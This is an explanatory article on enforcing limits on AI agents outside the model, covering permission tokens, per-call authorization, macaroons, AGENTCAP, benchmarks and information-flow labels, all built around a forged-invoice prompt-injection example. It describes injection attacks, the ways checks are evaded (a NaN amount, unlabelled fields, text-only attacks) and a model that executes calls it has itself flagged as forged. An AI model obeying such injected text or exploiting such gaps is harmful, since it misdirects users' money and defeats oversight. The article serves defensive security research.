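# Capability-based constraints and inference-time verification for deployed AI systems

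## Where a limit on an AI system can be enforced

Capability-based constraints and inference-time verification use software outside an AI model to limit what the model does while it is in use. A capability-based constraint allows an action only with a specific permission that the model cannot create for itself. Inference-time verification checks the model's output, or the computation behind it, before anyone relies on it. Inference time is when a trained model produces outputs. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Both techniques assume that this training will sometimes fail, and that something other than the model should then stop the action.

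### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that connects the model to tools such as an email client or a bank's payment interface. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A model running in this loop is called an agent.

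To propose a payment, a model produces a line such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. Only the harness's code can turn that line into a payment, so developers can put an enforcement point between the two. An enforcement point is a place in the software where an action waits until it passes a check. The written rules that the check applies are called its policy.

An agent's ability is what the model can do if nothing stops it, and its authority is the set of effects the system permits it to cause. A very able model has no authority over money if the harness holds no bank credentials, and even a weak model has a great deal of authority if it has an administrator's password. Writers on AI mostly use "capability" to mean ability, but "capability-based constraints" uses an older meaning from computer security, where a capability is an unforgeable token that grants one specific permission. Saltzer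 and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called it an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it.

### An invoice with the wrong payee

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read email and send money to pay a supplier's invoice. The assistant finds the invoice, along with an email from an attacker posing as the supplier, which gives new bank details and a different payee. If the model uses the new payee, the harness receives a well-formed call to a tool the task requires, for a purpose the user requested, and the money goes to the attacker.

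The email is a prompt injection, meaning that an attacker has planted instructions in material the model reads in order to redirect it. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's email as text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

Telling the model to be suspicious helps with some models and not with others. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a fully logged run with 509 executed calls. In 25 of them, the model stated that a claim was forged but made the call anyway in the same response. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did hold back after detecting a forgery. An operator who relies on this defense needs to know whether the deployed model does the same.

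How much damage an attacker can do depends on the credentials the agent holds. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) note in *AGENTCAP* that these often stay valid for an entire session. Because the agent already has permission, the attacker only needs to influence which payment it requests.

Security engineers encountered this failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

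Hardy found the obvious repairs inadequate. A check for the billing file's name would miss the next sensitive file that someone put in the directory, while a ban on the whole directory would block legitimate requests. The last time he wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own license and the user who invoked it. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority in this way. The payment assistant fits this description because it holds the user's authority to pay but takes the payee from someone who has no authority over the account. Hardy's remedy was a capability that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. Permission tokens for individual tool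 calls are based on the same idea.

### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Three of them come up constantly in work on agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job needs. It does not prevent errors, but it limits the damage they can do. To pay the invoice, the assistant needs permission to make a single payment of a known amount, not free use of the account for the rest of the day.

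Complete mediation is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Applied to agents, the principle requires checking every tool call, with its actual argument values, before it runs. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three common toolkits for building agents. All three provide tool gating, which determines what tools an agent can call. None provides by default a fixed per-call authorization, which would decide whether a particular call, with its argument values, may run.

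This difference matters for the invoice because tool gating has to allow `send_money` for the payment the user wants, which also allows a payment to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same limit when they had the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted data. This cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts that carry out the attacker's intended action, to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only read data while the attacker's goal required writing. In 17% of their test cases, however, the tools the user's task required were also enough for the attack.

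Under denial by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses everything except what a rule permits. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a genuine payee is missing from a list of permitted payees, the payment fails and someone complains, whereas a fraudulent payee missing from a list of forbidden ones gets paid, perhaps without anyone noticing. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's checker compared the amount with a ceiling, but a malformed amount got through. The corrected version permits only a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

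### Five places for a check

The diagram follows the agent loop and marks five positions where software can stop something.

```
 request, emails, web pages, tool results  <---------+
                    |                                |
            [1] INPUT CHECK                          |
                    |                                |
                  MODEL                              |
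                    |                                |
        [2] CHECK ON GENERATED TOKENS                |
                    |                                |
        +-----------+------------+                   |
        |                        |                   |
  finished answer            tool call               |
        |                        |                   |
 [3] ANSWER CHECK        [4] TOOL-CALL CHECK         |
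        |                        |                   |
      user              harness runs the tool        |
                                 |                   |
                     [5] OPERATING-SYSTEM CHECK      |
                                 |                   |
                     files, programs, network        |
                                 |                   |
                                 +---- result -------+
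```

An input check examines the email before the model reads it, but an honest notice that a supplier has changed banks can have the same wording as a fraudulent one. A check on generated tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text, not permission tokens) works while the model writes. It could, for instance, restrict the recipient field to accounts that the user has saved. An answer check examines the final reply before the user reads it. It can catch a wrong figure in a summary, but it is too late to stop a payment that the harness made several steps earlier.

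The tool call is the natural place to check for a wrong payee, because it contains the recipient and the amount as separate values. A check there can't stop an attack that works through text alone. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains an injection that tells the model always to pick it. The user gets a bad recommendation even though no tool is misused.

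A check in the operating system covers programs and network connections that never pass through the tool interface. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) note in *guardscope* that monitoring at this level observes nearly every action of the agent's processes but records no payload content. It would register a connection to the bank but not who was being paid. A check in front of the tool servers has full detail on each request that passes through it but no access to anything else, so measured coverage depends heavily on where the check is placed.

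### Fixed rules and trained judges

A deterministic check applies fixed rules and gives the same verdict on the same input. For the invoice, it might compare the recipient with a list of approved accounts. The email's wording can't affect that comparison, but the check will also block payment to a genuine new supplier until someone updates the list. A probabilistic check uses a trained model and is wrong some of the time. It might give the email and the proposed payment to a second model and ask whether they look right. This can cover situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but an attacker can also word the email to mislead the second model.

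A deterministic check can still be wrong, and a gap in its rule is there every time it runs. Two rates describe the errors of either kind of check. The miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and the false block rate is the share of harmless items it stops.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested deterministic rules and language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. A deterministic layer of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% of those 560, and one language-model judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, or 7 actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% alone missed 5.2% together, or 29 actions, so adding a second judge gave much less protection than the 1.1% miss rate expected from independent errors. Yang could not establish how much of the overlap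 in the judges' errors comes from actions that are hard to classify; the estimates range from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on the method.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the rules work. Part of the test material was used to tune or repair the rule set, and the rule layer missed 52.9% of actions from a domain that the rules did not target. Nobody was trying to evade the checks. Yang also counted an action as caught when a check only referred it to a human, which assumes that a human is available and decides well.

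*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests using hard blocking for violations that are both severe and certain, and probabilistic monitoring for early warning. That seems sensible, but the evidence is thin because the survey found no study in its collection that compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Most of the numbers in this field come from two benchmarks. AgentDojo, from Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates four environments with tools and data that change as the agent acts. Each environment has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same environment. In the banking environment, for example, one task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

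The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 attacked instances. Version 1.2.2, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used, has the same user tasks but 949 attacked instances. All of the added instances are in the Workspace environment, where the UK government's *AgentDojo* documentation lists 14 attacker goals, up from 6. According to the catalog entry for *agentdojo inspect*, a US government fork of the benchmark, the fork's developers wrote new Workspace goals about mass data theft, and the original project later adopted them. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, gives the current count for each environment.

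| Environment | User tasks | Attacked instances, 2024 | Attacked instances, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 629 | 949 |

As a result, Workspace now makes up 59% of the cases in any overall score, and banking, the environment closest to the invoice example, makes up 15%.

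Ordinary code determines whether a run succeeded by inspecting the state of the simulated environment and, for user tasks, the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language-model judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked instances in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attacked instances in which the attacker's goal is met.

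*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents follow attackers' instructions hidden in tool results. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Of the attacker instructions, 30 aim at direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 aim at stealing private data. Each test starts just after a tool has returned a result containing the attacker's instruction and checks what the agent does next, without having it work through a task. GPT-4, prompted to use tools, followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of valid cases, and in 47% when the researchers added a fixed phrase to reinforce the instruction.

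Without added defenses, newer models do better than older ones, though not uniformly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured undefended GPT-5.4 at 33.23% on AgentDojo and 11.95% on InjecAgent.

### What attack success and utility leave out

An attack success rate depends on the model, the harness and the set of attacks. On the 949 AgentDojo instances, the rate against undefended GPT-4o was 45.63% in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's runs and 57.69% in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, and it is safer to compare conditions within one paper.

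Fixed attacks also become less effective over time. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so any defense added to that model would score almost perfectly. When the attacks adapted to the defense, most defenses that had suppressed the fixed attack let a nontrivial share through. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a language model clean each tool result before the agent read it, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero. They also concluded that the benchmark was too easy.

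The attacker's goal matters as much as the wording of the attack. Many benchmark goals have nothing to do with the user's task, which may make them easier for a model to reject. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built attacks whose goals stay close to a legitimate result, such as an announcement that is right except for the starting time. All seven models they tested did worse on these than on the fixed benchmark goals. On language tasks, the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, rose from 3.2% to 36.7% when the attacker wanted a plausible but incorrect answer. An attack counted as successful if any of three attempts worked. In the running example, changing the payee on a real invoice is a goal of this kind, so the standard scores probably understate the risk.

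A low attack success rate can come from inaction. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act, so that they would be testing its resistance rather than its hesitation. Zhan and colleagues had met the same problem while building InjecAgent. About 30% of their draft attacker instructions lacked details that the tool required, and they filled these in by hand.

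Researchers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo requires the attacker's goal to be completed. Mellafe Zuvic counts any request by the model for an unauthorized action, in a sandbox where no real money moves, and reports a mean rate of 60.3% for 12 low-cost models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. A working check at the tool call could block all of these actions without changing those rates. Neither measure accounts for severity. One of AgentDojo's Workspace goals is to email a stranger the text "Hey, how is it going?", and it counts as much toward the total as emptying a bank account.

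Utility measurement also has gaps. InjecAgent does not measure utility, because its tool results are fixed in advance, so a defense that refused everything would get a perfect score. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that blanket refusal can produce a "false sense of security" on such tests, and recommends judging the whole sequence of actions instead of the final state. Definitions of utility also vary. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude runs with harmful side effects from utility under attack, whereas *SecOPD* can count a run in which an assistant pays the supplier and then the attacker as a success for both the user and the attacker.

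Neither rate measures the work of writing the policy or how well the policy fits tasks its author did not foresee. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each AgentDojo environment from the tool descriptions and the list of user tasks, and froze it before the runs. A company that deploys an assistant has the tool descriptions but seldom a complete list of what its users will ask for.

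## Permission tokens for individual tool calls

Tool gating is the crudest way to limit an agent. An operator can easily apply it by listing the permitted tools in the model's instructions, or more strictly by hiding the other tools from the model. Uppala (2026) tested both methods in *Prompts Don't Protect*. The stricter one used a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and its tools and can remove tools from the list before the model sees it.

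The test used a registry of 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which a forbidden tool looked like the best choice. In a quarter of them, the person making the request claimed to have the rank to override the restrictions. Without the proxy, each model saw between 71 and 182 tools, some permitted and some forbidden. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model called a forbidden tool.

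| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, written allowlist | Forbidden tools hidden by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The 0% follows from the design. The list the model chooses from omits hidden tools, and if the model names one anyway, a second check in the proxy refuses the call. This holds for any model and any wording, as long as nobody has tampered with the tool registry or the signed credential that states the agent's role.

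The allowlist figures are less reliable. Uppala required the models to call some tool in every task, so they could not decline. In a follow-up without that requirement, each model received 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of them, which suggests that the forced choice accounts for much of its 11.5%. Qwen called no tool in only 35%, compared with 86% behind the proxy. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026. A stronger one might follow a written list more closely, but an operator would have to measure that for each model.

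The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce the tool list, and it refused none of the permitted calls the models made while handling a separate set of 140 legitimate requests. On those requests, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the written list to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala attributes these changes to the change in which tools the models could see.

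### Checking the values in a call

Hiding tools does not help in the invoice case, because the danger is in the recipient. Mellafe Zuvic audited three toolkits and traced what happens to argument values like the recipient between the model's output and the tool.

In LangChain and LangGraph, the code looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. A developer can attach functions that observe the call, but their return values don't stop it. LlamaIndex works much the same way. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments, has a list of permitted actions and uses an access key whose scope the merchant can restrict, but within those limits it forwards the model's values for the amount, the customer and the price. A check of form can confirm that the amount is a number and the account is text, but an attacker's account number would also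 pass.

The audit covered only what the public code does by default. It did not cover any later checks by Stripe's servers, or the checks and human approval steps that developers can add themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent, and about two other toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen, by inspecting their code. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells access control for agents, so they have an interest in finding a gap, but anyone can read the code.

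Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a function that takes a proposed call and returns "allow" or "deny" without consulting a model. It has five stages. The scope stage denies any tool that the policy does not list. The authorization stage checks each restricted argument against a list of permitted values, so an unknown recipient fails. For tools that move money, the third stage requires an amount between zero and a ceiling. The fourth can require an idempotency key, a unique reference that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. This key must come from trusted software, not the model. The last stage denies by default, including when the checker itself has an error.

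The malformed amount that got past an early version was NaN ("not a number"), a special value in computer arithmetic. That version denied any amount greater than the ceiling, but every greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so NaN passed.

A suite of 48 adversarial calls exposed the bug, and the repaired version blocked all 48. Because the same calls were used to find the bug, the result is stronger evidence that the repair works than that the system can stop new attacks. In a second test, Mellafe Zuvic gave an attacking language model 40 tries and told it the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate denied all of them. Ten legitimate calls all went through, but that is too few to give a good estimate of the false block rate.

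The quality of ScopeGate's lists limits how well it works. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even during setup, because text that can alter the call could then also alter the list. The lists also stay fixed for the whole conversation. If a company has two hundred approved suppliers, ScopeGate will let the assistant pay any of them up to the ceiling, including one unrelated to the current invoice. To permit only one payment for one task, the system has to issue a permission during the conversation.

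### From operating systems to macaroons

Operating-system designers worked out this kind of permission in the 1960s. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such systems, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966. In their design, every running program had a list of capabilities, each of which named an object and its permitted uses. A program could access only the objects on its list. A subordinate program began with an empty list, and the parent program that started it could copy into that list only capabilities the parent held.

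The first working capability system ran on a PDP-1 minicomputer at MIT. It kept the list of capabilities in memory that only the operating system could change, so a program could not forge an entry. Hardy's KeyKOS used capabilities more widely, even for access to ordinary directories. Capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms that the systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, although Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage.

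An agent's tools often run on other companies' computers, where no shared operating system protects the list of permissions, so cryptography has to prevent forgery. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a credential for cloud services that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. Holders narrow it by adding caveats, which are conditions that a request must meet.

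Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a message and a secret key into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. If a bank issued a macaroon for the payment assistant, the chain of codes might look like this:

```
s0 = HMAC(bank's secret key, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = transfer")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "payee = the supplier's saved account")
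s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 900")
```

The bank hands out the identifier with `s0`. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a caveat by using the latest code as the key to compute the next one, and then passes on the caveats with only the final code. When a request arrives, the bank recomputes the chain from its secret key, compares the result with `s3`, and checks every caveat against the request. An agent that receives the macaroon with `s3` can add a fourth caveat, but it can't remove the limit on the amount because it would need `s2`, which it can't recover from `s3`.

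A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as a fresh approval from the finance department's server. The drawback of this simple construction is that only the service with the secret key can verify a macaroon. A macaroon is also a bearer credential, so a thief can use a stolen one unless a caveat ties it to a particular device or user.

*AIP* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents across organizations, contrasts macaroons with OAuth, the most widely deployed authorization standard, in which only the issuing server can narrow a permission. *AIP* also argues that macaroons' caveats are too simple for time limits, budgets and limits on tool arguments. That seems too harsh, since Birgisson and colleagues include time limits and argument limits among their examples. The objection is fairer for budgets, because something outside the credential has to count the calls.

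### AGENTCAP's tokens

AGENTCAP, the system from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, issues a token for each call that its policy approves. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the model proposes a call, it must also declare an intent from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. A software wrapper around the tools submits the call to a policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it signs a token, which a separate gateway verifies before forwarding the call.

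The token has thirteen fields. The values below follow the example policy for banking that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao publish, with invented times.

| Field | Value for the invoice payment |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | a unique reference |
| Agent | the payment assistant |
| Session | the current one |
| Action | write |
| Resource | transfers from the bank account |
| Declared intent | pay a bill |
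| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | a token for reading the balance |
| Groups subject to limits on combination | financial writes |
| Audit record | reference to the logged decision |

The policy engine signs these fields with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, so verification doesn't require a shared secret, as it does with a macaroon. Before forwarding a call, the gateway checks that the signature is valid, that the token hasn't expired or been revoked, and that it has calls remaining. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the token's action and resource match the request.

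The token has no fields for the recipient or the amount. AGENTCAP checks the recipient before it issues the token, so the protection depends on the wrapper sending the same recipient that it submitted for approval. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the wrapper. A macaroon with a caveat on the recipient would carry that restriction to the bank.

### Seven conditions and one invoice

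The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold. It checks them in order.

1. The agent is not in the sandbox, where AGENTCAP puts an agent after revoking all its tokens.
2. The policy's catalog contains the tool.
3. Every protected argument has an acceptable origin.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score reaches the tool's threshold.
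6. The agent already holds valid tokens, in the same session, for any tools that must come first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice to the supplier's saved account. The policy author has marked the user's request and the list of saved payees as trusted, and email text as untrusted. The assistant obtains a token to read the balance, opens the emails and finds the attacker's message with the new bank details. If the message deceives the model, it proposes `send_money` with the attacker's account and declares that it is paying a bill.

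The call meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because `recipient` is a protected argument and the attacker's account number appears only in an email. The policy engine issues no token, so the gateway does not forward the payment. The model receives the reason for the denial and can try an alternative.

The declared intent would not have helped, because paying a bill is a permitted purpose and the model supplies the declaration itself. The thirty-second expiry and the budget of one call would not have helped either, because the attacker needs only one payment. The budget applies to each token, not to the whole session, so a second payment requires a second token and must meet the seven conditions again.

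The case is harder if the user has never paid this supplier and the correct account number appears only in the invoice. The invoice also came by email, so the third condition blocks the genuine payment along with the fraudulent one. The policy author could mark the invoice's account field as trusted, but then a forged invoice would pass. AgentDojo has a similar task, in which the agent pays a bill stored in a file. *AutoDojo* separates tasks in which the user specifies everything from tasks in which the user names the action and the agent takes the details from what it reads. It observes that users typically leave details open, so a rule that works only for saved payees would often block genuine payments.

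### Passing a token to another agent

A supervising agent may give part of its work to a second agent. If it shares an ordinary credential, the second agent receives all of the first one's authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends passing on only the permissions that the sub-task needs, in tokens that build on macaroons.

According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the July 2026 revision of MCP's authorization rules ties each token to one server and allows short lifetimes, but provides no way to narrow authority as it passes from agent to agent. Practice lags behind even these rules, and they cite a measurement by Zhou and colleagues in which more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers exposed tools with no authentication.

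In AGENTCAP, a delegated token has to satisfy five relations to its parent. Write *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the call budget, *e* for the expiry time and *d* for the number of further delegations allowed, with a prime for the child:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

If the supervisor's payment token has one call and twenty seconds left, the worker can receive at most one call and twenty seconds, for the same kind of transfer. It can't use the token to read bank statements. The policy must also permit delegation between the two types of agent. Since *d* falls at every step, no delegation chain can go on indefinitely, and the example policy sets a maximum depth of three.

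A child token must keep its parent's action and resource, so the supervisor can't narrow a transfer token to a single payee, whereas the holder of a macaroon could. The relations also compare each child only with its parent, so a parent with one call left could give one call each to two workers without violating them. A system meant to allow only one payment therefore has to count calls across the whole family of tokens.

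To verify a delegated token, the gateway works back from the newest token to the one the policy engine issued. It checks each token's signature, limits and revocation status, and rejects the call if any check fails. Revoking the original token therefore disables every token derived from it. In two scripted scenarios, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token's permissions or use it in an unrelated session.

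Dantuluri and Sundi simulated the benefit with a similar system of their own. It issues a narrower token at every handover and ties it to the receiving agent's identity, so that a stolen copy fails elsewhere. Across 2,000 randomized scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 under a shared credential. The 1.5 is just the average size of the sub-tasks in the simulation, which involved no language model. In real systems, the damage still depends on the size of the task rather than the size of the company's systems.

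### The trust score

AGENTCAP also keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each agent and withdraws permissions as it falls. Every denial lowers the score, and so does any completed call that the surrounding software labels as anomalous. With the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8 and an anomaly removes 30% of its current score:

- after one anomaly, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.560
- after two, 0.560 × 0.7 = 0.392
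- after three, 0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274

The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly. After the third, its score drops below 0.3, and AGENTCAP revokes all its permissions and moves it to the sandbox. This is meant to catch an agent that keeps probing for a gap in the policy.

The effect comes sooner for payments. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for `send_money`, so the agent can't obtain a new payment token after a single denial. The score recovers slowly because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the distance to 1. By that formula, an agent at 0.560 needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8. An attacker whose email provokes one denied payment therefore fails to steal the money but stops the assistant from paying the real supplier, at least until someone steps in.

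Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations. Sandboxing began after one to ten anomalies, depending on the configuration, and the legitimate request in each trial still went through. At the default settings, however, the published banking rule would have blocked a payment request made after a first denial. A lower threshold for payments would avoid this lockout but give an attacker more tries.

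### What AGENTCAP achieved

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AgentDojo and InjecAgent with and without AGENTCAP, keeping the tasks, attacks and model settings the same.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with AGENTCAP | Fall in benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
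| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

On AgentDojo, the drops of 3.1 and 7.2 points correspond to three and seven of the 97 tasks. InjecAgent has no tasks without an attack, so the researchers built 51 from its user requests, and the drops there correspond to two tasks and one task. They ran each condition only once, and GPT-5.4's answers vary from run to run, so chance could explain part of these differences, though it can't plausibly explain the drop in attack success.

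Under attack, the agents completed about as many AgentDojo tasks with AGENTCAP as without it. GPT-4o completed 74.88% with it and 73.61% without it, while GPT-5.4 completed 75.04% with it and 75.68% without it. GPT-4o also kept more utility with AGENTCAP than with Progent, a rival system in which a model writes the rules at the start of each task.

Permission tokens add negligible computing time. Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds, verifying one took 79.9, and a chain of three delegations took 151.4. These times are all under 0.2 milliseconds, while a language model typically needs at least half a second to respond.

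A small scripted comparison suggests that an expiry time and a call budget are not enough to stop malicious calls. With its full set of checks, AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls in one scenario. A reduced version, whose tokens had only an expiry time and a call budget, let eight calls through before the budget ran out. These two restrictions are the easiest to add to an existing credential, but they apply equally to the attacker's calls and the user's.

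### Which attacks remain

The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o fall into three groups. In one, the attacker only wants the model to write something. An assistant that tells the user "the supplier has changed banks, please use this account" makes no tool call, so AGENTCAP has nothing to check.

Other attacks use arguments that the policy leaves unprotected. The example banking rule protects the recipient but not the amount, so under that rule alone, an email could make the assistant overpay the right supplier. ScopeGate's ceiling would limit the loss, and an operator could use both checks.

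In the third group, the argument is protected, but the attacker's value came through a field that the policy author had not labelled. For example, an account number in an attachment's title might pass, even though the same number would fail if it were in an email's text. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe this group and the unprotected arguments as gaps in the policy rather than failures of enforcement. They have built an analyzer that finds conflicting rules before deployment, and they suggest extending it to flag such gaps. The distinction does little to help operators, because they have to write the policy.

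AGENTCAP can't stop the text-only attacks, so a score of zero for GPT-5.4 means that the model did not carry out any of them in that run. The result depends on both the model and the gate. The same gate around another model could score worse, as it did with GPT-4o.

No attacker in these tests adapted to AGENTCAP, and the researchers list adaptive attacks as future work. Some other defenses that restrict an agent's actions still protected against the adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo*. Persuasive text can't make a signature check accept a forged token. Unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields are more promising targets, and a fixed set of attacks would hit them only by luck.

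Even a perfect policy engine would not prevent misuse within a token's scope. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* tested tokens that allowed an agent to delete files in a specified location. In 1,350 sandbox trials, no file outside a token's scope was deleted, including in 83 attempts to delete one. The checks are deterministic, so this mainly confirms that the code works. But when the request came from a deputy that held a valid token, files inside the scope were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor allowed these deletions because the token permitted them.

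## Restricting actions by the origin of the data

AGENTCAP checks where the values of a few protected arguments came from. Information-flow control tracks the origin of all the data an agent handles. The harness labels everything a tool returns, works out labels for whatever the agent derives from it, and uses them to decide whether to allow each tool call. Because the decision is based on these labels, the harness never has to determine whether an email is malicious.

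### Labels and joins

A label records how far to trust the data (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality). *SPA* (2026) traces these two parts to two older models of computer security. Bell and LaPadula's model keeps sensitive data away from destinations not authorized to receive it, and Biba's model keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require more trustworthy inputs.

In the simplest scheme, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). Data may move only in the direction given by the order ⊑, where T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. For instance, public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one. Combining the two parts gives four labels. (T, L) is the least restrictive and (U, H) the most, while (T, H) and (U, L) have no order between them.

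When an agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a summary draws on secret company accounts and a public web page, its label is (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

Real documents have particular readers, so the confidentiality part can list them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of one document that users A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only people who may read both may read a text that combines them:

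{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

An integrity label can likewise list possible writers, but the join is the union of the lists. If A, B and C can write to the first document and B, C and D to the second, any of the four may have contributed to the combined text. In both cases, combining data can add restrictions but not remove them.

Software can track which variables contribute to a result in an ordinary program. Nobody can yet do this precisely inside a language model, so the basic method assumes that everything in the model's context influenced everything it wrote. The context's label is the join of the labels of all its messages, and every tool call the model proposes inherits that label.

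### Two policies and one invoice

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the trusted-action policy, a consequential call such as a payment may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Under the permitted-flow policy, a call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is also allowed to read the data. For an email, those readers are the recipients.

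In the invoice example, the user's request is trusted and the emails are not. Once the assistant has opened the attacker's email, its context is untrusted, so a payment to the attacker's account violates the trusted-action policy.

The permitted-flow policy does not block this payment, because sending money to an account number the attacker supplied reveals no secret. The policy does apply if the email also asks for last year's bank statements "for verification". The label on the statements lists the user as their only reader, so the harness blocks sending them to the attacker's address.

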